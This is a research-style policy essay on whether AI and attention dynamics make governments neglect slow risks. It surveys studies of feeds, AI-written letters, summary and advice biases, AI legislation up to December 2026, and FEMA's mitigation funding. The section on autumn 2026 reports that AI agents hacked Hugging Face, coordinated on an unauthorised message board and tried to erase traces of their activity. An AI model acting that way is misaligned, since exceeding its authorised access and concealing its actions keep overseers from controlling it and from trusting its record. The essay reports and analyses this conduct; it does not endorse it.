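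X's algorithm still seems to emphasise hostile posts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found 39% more toxic content and 32% more polarising content in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological feed.

These studies measured anger, hostility, partisanship and policy priorities, but none measured time horizon, the outcome that bears directly on myopia. It would be easy to add. After users had spent several weeks on different feeds, researchers could ask them to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, as Bechtel and Mannino asked their respondents to do.

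### What reaches officials

AI can also affect which problems people seem to care about by writing to officials on their behalf. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,000 emails to over 7,000 American state legislators, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Undergraduates wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the rest. The emails took left-wing or right-wing positions on six issues, including guns, taxes and health care. Kreps and Kriner reported in a Brookings article that response rates to the student-written and AI-written emails differed by only 2% overall, and not at all on three of the issues.

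Legislators' offices evidently did not ignore the letters GPT-3 wrote, and current models write far better. But replying takes an office very little effort, and the experiment did not test whether any of the letters changed a vote or moved an issue up the agenda.

In June 2025, Southern California's air quality board considered rules that would have encouraged people to replace gas heaters with electric heat pumps. More than 20,000 comments opposing the rules came through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology. The board rejected the rules seven to five. A spokesperson called the number of comments unusually high, and environmental and health groups have asked officials to investigate whether much of the opposition was fake, Canary Media reported.

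One changed vote would have tied the board, so the comments could have mattered. But some members might have opposed the rules anyway, and a letter written with AI may still express a real resident's opinion. Mass campaigns also work without AI-written letters. AI mainly makes it easier to vary the letters, so that an official who would easily recognise 20,000 identical letters as one campaign sees what look like 20,000 separate opinions.

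The effect on slow risks depends on who uses these tools. The heater rules would soon have imposed costs on heater buyers and gas companies, while the benefits of cleaner air would have been spread thinly over many years and 17 million residents. People facing an immediate cost have a stronger reason to pay for a campaign. If that is typical, letters that are easy to produce will tend to favour urgent issues. However, they also make it easier for a small group worried about a levee to be heard.

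### What AI summaries keep

An official with 20,000 comments to read will probably rely on a summary. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific abstracts and articles to test whether the summaries kept the limits of the findings. They checked whether summaries dropped limits on who a finding applied to, put past results into the present tense or turned findings into recommendations. For example, "sirens reduced deaths in three of the five towns" might become "sirens save lives".

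The odds of containing a broad claim were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries of medical articles as for expert summaries of the same articles. Because this ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, if 20% of the expert summaries contained a broad claim, about 55% of the models' summaries would, not 97%.

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies raised the odds of a broad claim by about 90% in summaries of abstracts. Settings that made the output less random reduced the odds by 76%. Summaries by the three Claude models were not significantly more likely to generalise than the original abstracts, while LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in about 70% of cases. All ten models date from early 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

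Overstatement in summaries could help slow-moving risks get attention. A warning about a levee that may fail within 20 years comes with more qualifications than a report of a burst pipe, so a summary can leave out more of them. Without those qualifications, the warning would sound more certain and officials might pay more attention to it, but they would lack the probabilities they need to decide whether the risk justifies the spending.

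People make similar mistakes. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), which examines how language models communicate risk, gives the example of a 2015 announcement by the World Health Organization's cancer agency, which classified processed meat as a known cause of cancer. The announcement alarmed many people, largely because it did not make clear that the classification concerned whether processed meat could cause cancer, not how much it raised the risk.

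A preference for recent documents would more directly reduce the attention given to slow risks. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), Fang, Tao and colleagues asked seven language models to rank passages by how well they answered a query, then added invented publication dates. All seven models moved passages with newer dates up the list, although the rest of the text was unchanged. The average date of the top ten passages became up to 4.78 years more recent, and some passages moved by up to 95 places. The effect was weaker in larger models.

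Recent documents often deserve priority, since an old flood map may leave out a whole housing estate. But the best evidence of a slow change may be a survey from 15 years ago. An AI search tool that favours recent documents would be less useful for reminding officials of old warnings, one of the main hopes for AI in government. Ranking documents differs from summarising them, though, so a tool that ranks an older survey lower might still mention it in a summary.

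Peters and Chin-Yee tested chatbots and the models behind them, not tools that governments use. The best evidence from inside government is the evaluation of Consult, the British consultation tool, which tended to miss themes rather than add wrong ones. The evaluation doesn't show whether the missed themes were more often about slow risks. Researchers could check by describing the same risk through a vivid personal story in some consultation responses and a dry statistic in others, then counting how often the summary included each version.

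### What AI advisers recommend

A language model that gives too little weight to the future might advise officials to repair the roads and leave the levee for later. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that all the models it tested discounted future money more steeply than people do, but newer results mostly suggest the opposite.

*EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum later. Their choices implied yearly interest rates from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Changing the user's name made almost no difference.

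Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard psychological questionnaire about money now or later. They measured impatience with a number *k*, where a sum's value today is the sum divided by (1 + *k* × the delay in days). The value of *k* was about 0.013 for people and between three and eight times lower for the models. The rates from both studies imply quite different values for a payment of $100 in 180 days:

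| Whose choices | Value today of $100 in 180 days |
| --- | --- |
| People, in the questionnaire | $30 |
| Models, in the questionnaire | $56 to $77 |
| Models, in *EconEvals* | $95 to $98 |

The models look patient in both studies partly because the people they were compared with were so impatient. The large gap between the two sets of models may come partly from differences in the questions, so neither study gives a discount rate that we could expect a model to use for flood defences.

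Such differences could change a recommendation. In the invented county, the warning system was worth $2.4 million if the flood came in year five, compared with $1.5 million for the road repairs. The warning system would be worth about $2.0 million today at GPT-5 mini's rate, but only $1.4 million at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. By this calculation, 14 of the 16 models would recommend the warning system and the other two the road repairs.

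This assumes that a model treats public harm like a user's $100, which nobody has shown. It also assumes that the official lets the model choose the discount rate. When *EconEvals* specified an interest rate, the 15 models it tested chose correctly at least 94% of the time on average. A government that already uses a 3% discount rate for bridges could tell an AI adviser to use the same rate for floods.

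Other studies give less reason to trust models' judgment about time. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models extra money for waiting, and varied the amount and the delay. A sensible chooser would wait more often as the reward grew and less often as the delay lengthened, but most of the models did not do so consistently. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. An official could therefore make a model's answer favour the short term or the long term by changing the instructions.

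AI systems can also make the opposite mistake and favour the long term when a need is urgent. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline for using the money. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. A small Qwen model still chose the larger sum about half the time, while the best commercial models chose the smaller sum in at least 95% of cases. In policy work, a weak model might recommend a levee that takes ten years to build when the town needs sirens by next summer.

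### Long-term advice and the model's own opinions

The obvious way to make a model's advice less short-sighted is to tell it to think about the long term. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests what else this changes. The researchers created 100 fictional American voters and asked four models to vote on their behalf in two ways. In one, the model predicted how the voter would vote. In the other, it estimated how each outcome would affect the voter's welfare over time, and the researchers combined the short-term and long-term estimates using different weights.

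Emphasising the long term moved the votes towards expert opinion on subjects where experts broadly agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On contested subjects, however, the votes moved towards the model's default position, which is the position it gave when it had no voter to represent. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Across the contested policies, GPT-4o's votes matched its default position 63% of the time when it predicted the voter's choice and 83% of the time when the calculation emphasised the long term.

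The improvement on the expert-backed policies is hard to interpret because all four models already agreed with the experts by default. Thinking about the long term may have improved the votes, or it may have let the models rely more on their own views, which happened to be right on those subjects. A better test would use problems where the model's default answer is wrong but a careful comparison of long-term harms gives the right one.

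*Advising or Convincing?* (2026), which tested models on 50 public policy questions, points to a similar problem with ordinary advice. When users asked the models to argue for one side, they did so whatever their own position. When users asked for advice on a real decision, the models responded less to the users' stated preferences, while the models' own opinions had as much influence as before. An adviser that doesn't simply agree with an official may be useful, particularly if the official is neglecting a levee. But the official may not realise that some of the advice reflects the model's politics rather than the evidence.

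### Risk scores and wording

Officials also need to know how serious each risk is to decide what to fund first. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), senior security experts consistently gave higher risk scores than five language models did. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that models' estimates resembled those of the more conservative human experts, so the paper's risk totals may be too low. In some cases, the models also estimated that AI would help attackers less with a hard task than with an easier one, while human experts estimated the opposite.

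If a model halved every risk score, urgent and slow risks would stay in the same order. But officials could still make the wrong choice when they compared a score with a fixed threshold. The invented county should buy its warning system if the chance of a flood is above 6.25%, so it would wrongly decide against buying if the model reported a true 10% chance as 5%. Evidence of a bias towards the urgent would have to show that models underestimate hidden risks by more than visible ones, and both of these studies dealt only with computer security.

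Advice can also change with the wording of the question. An official might ask about sirens that would save 40 of 100 people, or say that 40 more would die without the sirens. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared gain and loss wordings in seven models and found that the advice changed category in 32% of 6,644 comparisons. Almost all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 42 comparisons (0.6%) switched between yes and no. The models also rated a risk as slightly more serious when it was worded as a loss.

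Wording can change models' choices much more in artificial problems. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflicted. The models chose one of the options 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% of the time in the other. *FramingQA* (2026) found that even accurate models could change their answers to questions in law, medicine and finance when the wording changed. It tested nine open models, so its results may not apply to the strongest commercial ones.

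More information makes models somewhat less sensitive to whether a choice is worded as a gain or a loss. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), each model could read several cards about a problem before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. The difference in choices between the two wordings shrank in most models, but it was reliably small in only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and number of cards. Another 10 still showed a clear effect, and 6 were inconclusive. The study also cites work by Ge and colleagues that found reasoning models largely insensitive to such wording.

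Putting the probabilities into one standard form is a simple precaution that seems to work better. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, it reduced the share of comparisons in which the advice changed, from 34% to 7%. An agency could require this for every question its staff put to an AI adviser. Otherwise a department could word its request to favour the project it wanted funded, whether that was an urgent project or a long-term one such as a levee.

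### Which links have evidence

Researchers have measured something relevant at every step, but they have rarely tested whether AI systems give less priority to a slow risk than to an equally serious urgent one. The closest finding is that models favour documents with newer dates, which is only indirect evidence because a new document can describe a slow risk.

| Step | What researchers have measured | What salience capture still assumes |
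| --- | --- | --- |
| What the public sees | Engagement ranking promotes anger and can change people's policy priorities | It favours urgent problems over slow ones |
| What reaches officials | Legislators answered AI-written letters about as often as students' letters | The letters change decisions and mostly concern urgent problems |
| What summaries keep | Some models overstate findings and favour newer documents | They drop slow risks more often than urgent ones |
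| What AI advises | Most recent models tested are fairly patient, but instructions and wording can change their advice | Their advice neglects hidden risks, and officials follow it |

A single experiment could test the whole chain. Researchers would write 60 reports about problems in an invented county, some visible and some slow. They would decide in advance how likely each harm was, how much damage it would do and how much of that damage a given sum of money would prevent. A few of the slow risks would sound alarming but be trivial, so that favouring slow risks would not always be right.

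Members of the public would first read the reports as posts in a feed, and their clicks and replies would train an engagement ranker. Some would also write to the county with a chatbot's help. Researchers would then pool the reports and letters. Experienced government staff, the engagement ranker, and a language model told to weigh long-term harm would each select ten items for a briefing. Researchers would randomly assign real local officials to one of the three briefings. In each group, half the officials would read the original documents, and the other half would read an AI summary with a recommendation.

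Each official would then divide $10 million among the county's problems. Because the researchers would know the value of every project, they could score each budget by the harm it averted, as a percentage of the maximum possible. If scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two briefings with 80% probability would take about 390 officials in each group, or nearly 1,200 in all. That is a large sample, but Sheffer and colleagues surveyed more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada.

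If officials given the engagement ranker's briefing averted less harm than those given the staff's, that would directly support salience capture. If those given the language model's briefing averted the most, that would support the view that AI can help governments notice slow risks. Researchers would need to include slow risks that worry the left and others that worry the right, because otherwise the model might do well simply because its political bias suited the problems. If all three groups did equally well, the selection of information would probably matter less than either view implies.

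Officials dividing an invented budget don't answer to voters, so the researchers could tell a random half of them that residents of their own towns would see how they had divided the money. If that half gave more to visible problems than the other half did, whichever briefing they had read, the main obstacle would be the wish to please voters, which a better briefing would not remove.

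## Whether AI regulation has followed visible incidents

Nobody has yet run such an experiment, but governments have been making decisions about AI for several years. If those decisions are myopic, most AI laws should follow visible harms, and warnings about future harm should lead to few. From 2023 to December 2026, this was roughly true of the US Congress, but not of California, New York or the European Union.

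### What prompted each measure

The table classifies each measure by what mainly prompted it: a visible harm, a warning about harm that had not yet happened, or industrial policy (here, helping a country's own companies compete). Times run from a bill's introduction to its signature or veto, unless the table gives another starting point.

| Measure | Main prompt | Time taken | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
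| EU AI Act's systemic-risk duties (2024) | Warning | About 3 years for the whole Act | Yes |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Warning | 8 months | No, vetoed |
| US Take It Down Act (2025) | Visible harm | 11 months | Yes |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Warning | 9 months | Yes |
| California's companion chatbot law (2025) | Visible harm | 8 months | Yes |
| US order against state AI laws (December 2025) | Industrial policy | 7 months after Congress took up a similar idea | Only on federal agencies |
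| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Warning | 9 months | Yes, from 2027 |
| US order on early access to models (June 2026) | Warning | About 2 months after the model that alarmed officials | Not on companies |
| White House accord with AI companies (September 2026) | Warning and incident | About 3 weeks after the warnings | No |
| Three bills in Congress (December 2026) | Warning and incident | Not yet law | Would be |

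The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a request. Its sponsors acted after teenage boys circulated fake nude images of girls at their schools, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. California's companion chatbot law came after a Florida mother sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The law requires operators to have a plan for responding to users who talk about killing themselves, and it lets people sue operators that break it.

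No comparable harm preceded SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Both require the developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. They became law about as quickly as the two laws that followed visible harms. However, California took about 20 months to get from its first bill to a law, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024.

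The laws differ more in what they require than in how long they took. People can go to prison for violating the Take It Down Act, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose their own safety plans and follow them. SB 53's eventual effect is still open. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will matter well beyond the state.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and lawmakers worked out the duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT had made such models famous. ChatGPT's release was not a harmful incident. Since August 2025, companies whose models pose "systemic risk" have had to assess and reduce that risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying separate duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, citing competitiveness and late technical standards. Many of these duties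 would be delayed from August 2026 until as late as December 2027.

That delay is hard to explain if myopia means only neglecting future harms, because biased hiring software is already hurting people, while most systemic risks are still forecasts. But applicants whom the software rejects rarely find out why, so the delay is easier to explain if myopia also means neglecting harms that are hard to see.

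Lawmakers have also done little about structural risks. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. If officials slowly lost the ability to check AI systems, there would be no single incident, so the definition would not cover it. The EU AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly, but its code of practice lists just four risks for every company to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The warnings that have led to laws were mostly about sudden disasters, which are easy to picture.

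Visible harm does not guarantee a law either. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety has stalled repeatedly in Congress, although parents have testified for years about how their children were harmed.

The ten rows in the table can't settle whether AI regulation follows visible incidents. Of the five binding laws, three followed warnings and two followed visible harms, so reclassifying a single law could reverse the count. New York's governor also modelled the final RAISE Act on SB 53, so the two laws are not independent cases. There is also no control group, because nobody can observe what California would have done in a year without lawsuits over chatbots.

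Larger counts are hard to interpret for a different reason. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that recorded AI incidents rose by 56% in 2024, to 233, while American states passed 131 laws on AI, up from 49 the year before. Both could have risen simply because more people were using AI. The incident count also relies heavily on news reports, so it would rise if journalists became more interested in AI, even if AI did no more harm. A better study would take a random sample of bills, including the many that failed, and have researchers record what prompted each one without knowing whether it passed.

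### The autumn of 2026

The US government had begun to respond to warnings before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that summer. In June, President Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days with new models before releasing them more widely. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that he had recently backed away from an earlier order inspired partly by Mythos, a model that Anthropic, its developer, called too dangerous to release to the public.

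The hacking became public in July. Brad Carson, who runs an advocacy group for AI regulation, describes the investigators' findings in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down* (2026). The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board and had tried to erase traces of their activity.

But the burst of attention came about seven weeks later, set off by people's warnings. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a safety-minded researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, citing the hacking as one of his reasons, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned.

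Members of Congress reacted at once. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill, which would set up a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. They argued in a letter obtained by Solender (2026) for *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. They had introduced the bill a year earlier, before the swarms existed, so they had a proposal ready when the issue drew attention, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

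The opportunity to legislate passed without a vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess ending after the November election, and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Democrats also seemed willing to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber from January, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

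Two weeks after his post about the hoax, Trump signed an accord with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. It is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to adopt internal controls, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the auditors' findings. Some were already doing part of this, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The same day, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

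The administration followed up with a task force, which Trump announced on October 4 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Stan reported that the task force had told the companies to report incidents (*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). In December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for the accord's four goals, including the end of that month for hiring auditors (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The accord remains voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

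By early December Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI and had passed none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities.

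These bills are much stronger than what Congress was discussing in the spring. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the December bills would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act had Republican sponsors in July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the stronger proposals may be harder to pass.

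### Whether the surge counts against policy myopia

The events of the autumn could be read as contradicting the theory, because lawmakers from both parties wanted to act on a forecast when hardly anyone had suffered visible harm from a rogue AI system. They could also be read as a clear example of disproportionate information processing, because researchers had been warning publicly about extinction since at least 2023 and Congress did little until the warnings became impossible to ignore.

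The choice between these readings depends partly on how much lawmakers learned in September. Suppose a senator thought there was a 5% chance that the danger was serious. If company leaders were four times as likely to call for a slowdown when the danger was serious as when it was not, hearing them do so should raise the estimate to about 17%. Spending more than three times as long on the problem might then be proportionate. But if the leaders might also want regulation for commercial reasons, and were only 1.5 times as likely to call for a slowdown when the danger was serious, the estimate should rise to only about 7%.

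There is some reason to suspect mixed motives. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Trump instead found it suspicious that leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt their own companies. But a warning is usually more credible when it costs the speaker money.

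Congress's failure to pass an AI law is weak evidence of myopia, because Congress has trouble passing laws on almost anything. When reporters asked about AI, Senator Rick Scott replied that Congress had not managed to pass a budget. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. This looks more like friction than inattention, since members had already spent time on the bills and needed the leadership's consent to go further.

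Congress's priorities in December are a better hint of myopia. In the same week that the two new bills appeared, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at House and Senate hearings about chips allegedly diverted to China. Unlike a structural risk, the scandal had a recognisable person at its centre. Still, national security is a good reason to hold such hearings, and they may not have taken time from the safety bills.

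For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. The legislators engaged with stories at least as much as with expert information, which suggests that stories about people matter even for technical subjects. Coxon's resignation gave Congress such a story, which years of technical reports had not. If that is why members responded, the surge concerned a slow risk but was still driven by salience.

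### The votes on data centers

Voters had more immediate concerns about AI. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centers in nearly every case. Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

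These costs were near and easy to see, and opponents got results quickly, as the theory predicts. Even the September accord came with promises to address them. Trump said the executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs.

But the comparison with Congress is unfair in one respect, because residents needed only a majority on a single question, while a federal law needs the approval of both chambers and usually the president. Gilens and colleagues found that statewide referendums on disaster prevention have also passed at a high rate, so direct votes can help address slow problems as well as visible ones. A fairer test would put a data center measure on the same ballot as a measure about dependence on AI suppliers or human review of AI decisions.

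Earlier research also suggests that the public has more influence when AI affects people's finances. Daniel Schiff's *Framing Contestation and Public Influence on Policymakers* (2024) compared about five million tweets about AI with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and 2020. When the public talked more about AI's economic side, members later did too, but the public had no special influence on how much members talked about ethics. People who tweet are not representative of the public, and the fact that members followed the public does not prove that the public influenced them.

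The local votes might slow the development of AI, because AI companies need data centers. A town worried about its water supply could reduce a risk from AI that it never considered. Trump predicted that continued opposition would push data centers overseas, where American regulators would have less control over them.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who study the harms of language models, replied that the letter concentrated on hypothetical risks and ignored existing harms, such as worker exploitation and the spread of biased output. Their worry follows from the attention account, because officials who spend time on extinction risk have less time to address discrimination. Sinha made a similar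 complaint about the debate in September 2026.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make the public less concerned about AI's immediate harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

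This is good evidence that one worry does not displace another in people's minds, but it does not show that the same is true of a legislature. Participants could say they were very worried about everything without giving anything up, while a committee that schedules one hearing has to give up another. Seeing a single set of headlines also differs from seeing three months of coverage. A stricter version of the experiment would ask participants to divide ten hours of hearings among several AI problems.

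In *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023), Erich Grunewald looked outside the laboratory for signs that growing interest in extinction from AI had reduced concern about its present harms. Grunewald examined policy, online searches, the followings of prominent critics and the funding of their organisations, and found no such signs. Concern about present harms may even have benefited, because people who start reading about one AI risk can come across others. However, the evidence covers only a few months, and concern about present harms might have grown faster without the competition.

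California is a small but useful example of a legislature addressing a forecast catastrophe and a visible harm in the same session. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 and the companion chatbot law two weeks later. Congress may have less room to do both. NPR found that protecting children was one of the few areas where its members might agree on AI, and a fight over extinction could use up the time for it. But Congress had failed to pass its children's internet safety bill for years before the surge, so distraction can't be the main reason for that failure. The complaint about distraction is more convincing for structural risks such as who will own AI, which get little attention in a debate about whether it will kill everyone.

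### Whether an accident would bring better rules

"We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press in September. Some people who worry about AI therefore hope that an accident serious enough to alarm the public, but short of a catastrophe, will bring the rules that warnings have not. Solender gives some historical support for this, noting that after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol, Congress passed $1.2 trillion of infrastructure spending, a $280 billion law on semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades, all with votes from both parties.

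These examples are limited evidence that an accident leads Congress to fix its cause. The gun law came about a month after a school shooting in Texas, but neither the infrastructure law nor the semiconductor law was mainly a response to the attack or the virus. Those two laws show only that Congress can invest for the long term in unsettled times.

The usual reply to the hopeful view is that alarmed lawmakers write rules for the last incident. Whether an accident does more good than harm depends on the quality of the rules that follow as well as their chance of passing. Suppose good rules would avert $10 billion of harm and have a 20% chance of passing, and an accident that does $2 billion of damage raises that chance to 50%. The expected benefit of the rules rises from $2 billion to $5 billion, a gain that exceeds the damage by $1 billion. But if haste halves the value of the rules, the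 expected benefit rises only to $2.5 billion, and the accident causes a net loss of $1.5 billion.

Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within seven weeks of the September 11, 2001 attacks. It did not reorganise the intelligence agencies until December 2004, after a commission had investigated what went wrong. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) calls for a similar commission on AI that would produce its first report within six months. Baird also wants Congress to require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside the companies straight away. The commission would reduce the danger of hasty rules, though public attention might move on before it reported.

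The Hugging Face hacking was close to the kind of accident that people with the hopeful view have in mind. Five months later it had contributed to a voluntary accord and stronger bills, but no binding federal law. Carson's proposals fit the incident closely: mandatory reporting of incidents during training and testing, guaranteed access for auditors, and binding standards for risky internal tests. All three seem sensible, but none would do much about dependence on AI or concentrated power. However, the July version of the FRONTIER Act already included audits and incident reports. Its sponsors had published a draft before the public knew of the hacking, so in this case alarm mostly strengthened existing proposals.

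Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, doubts that later shocks will work so well, because once AI is disrupting jobs, elections and relations between countries, governments will receive so many wake-up calls that they will struggle to tell which ones matter. Leicht compares making AI policy to pouring concrete for a dam, which calls for a steady hand. Leicht would rather help governments prepare for the disruption than design detailed rules for systems that do not yet exist. Even the right wake-up call may come too late for a state that has not built up expertise. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months.

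## Whether institutions can protect slow problems from the news cycle

Lawmakers who expect public attention to fade can act while it lasts to make prevention harder to abandon. Some have set money aside or created offices to represent future generations. Others have put long-term targets into law or written rules that take effect automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. Several of these arrangements have now been through a crisis or a change of government, so we can see which ones survived.

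### Money set aside in advance

Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), FEMA's largest programme for reducing disaster damage in advance, ties prevention funding to disaster relief. For each major disaster, the president may set aside an amount equal to 6% of the estimated aid under seven sections of the main disaster law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Pre-Disaster Mitigation* (2023). If that aid came to $20 billion in one year, BRIC could receive $1.2 billion. Disasters that draw attention to relief can therefore increase funding for prevention too. Congress added another $200 million a year for 2022 to 2026.

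The rule lets the president set the money aside but does not require it. It also gives prevention less money when relief spending falls, so declaring fewer disasters would also shrink BRIC, as the Congressional Research Service has pointed out. In 2021 the Service found it unclear whether unused money would stay reserved for prevention.

In April 2025, FEMA announced that it was ending BRIC. It cancelled the next funding round, stopped funding projects it had selected but not yet formally approved, and tried to move more than $4 billion from prevention back to the relief fund. No new disaster prompted the decision, which came amid calls from the homeland security secretary to overhaul FEMA, according to Bloomberg Government's *FEMA’s Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful* (2025).

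Twenty states sued in July. FEMA told the court that it had never ended the programme, but federal judge Richard Stearns (2025) ruled in *Memorandum and Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* that it had, and that ending it was unlawful. One law forbids substantial cuts to FEMA's functions unless Congress approves them. The 2024 spending law bars officials from shifting money within an account to raise or lower funding for grant programmes. Other provisions guarantee each state a minimum amount and require FEMA to offer the extra $200 million each year. BRIC was saved by these protections, which Congress had written separately from the 6% rule, and by states with enough at stake to go to court over them, while the 6% rule itself did little.

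The ruling protected the money but did not oblige FEMA to approve any particular project. Three months later, Stearns (2026), in *Order to Enforce the Court’s Summary Judgment Order*, found that FEMA had kept the money in the mitigation account but had left much else undone. FEMA then offered $1 billion in one round covering two years. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026) reports that about $5.1 billion was available for the programme, and that the government had set aside no new money for it since March 2025.

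Grants have resumed slowly. In October 2026, FEMA announced more than $896 million for recovery and resilience, of which just over $2.7 million, or 0.3%, was for BRIC projects (FEMA, 2026). Another $90 million went to a separate prevention programme that pays for work after a disaster. FEMA was still approving BRIC projects in November, according to WWAY's *FEMA approves more than $187 Million for North Carolina toward hazard mitigation* (2026). But *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) found communities scaling back projects they had planned for years.

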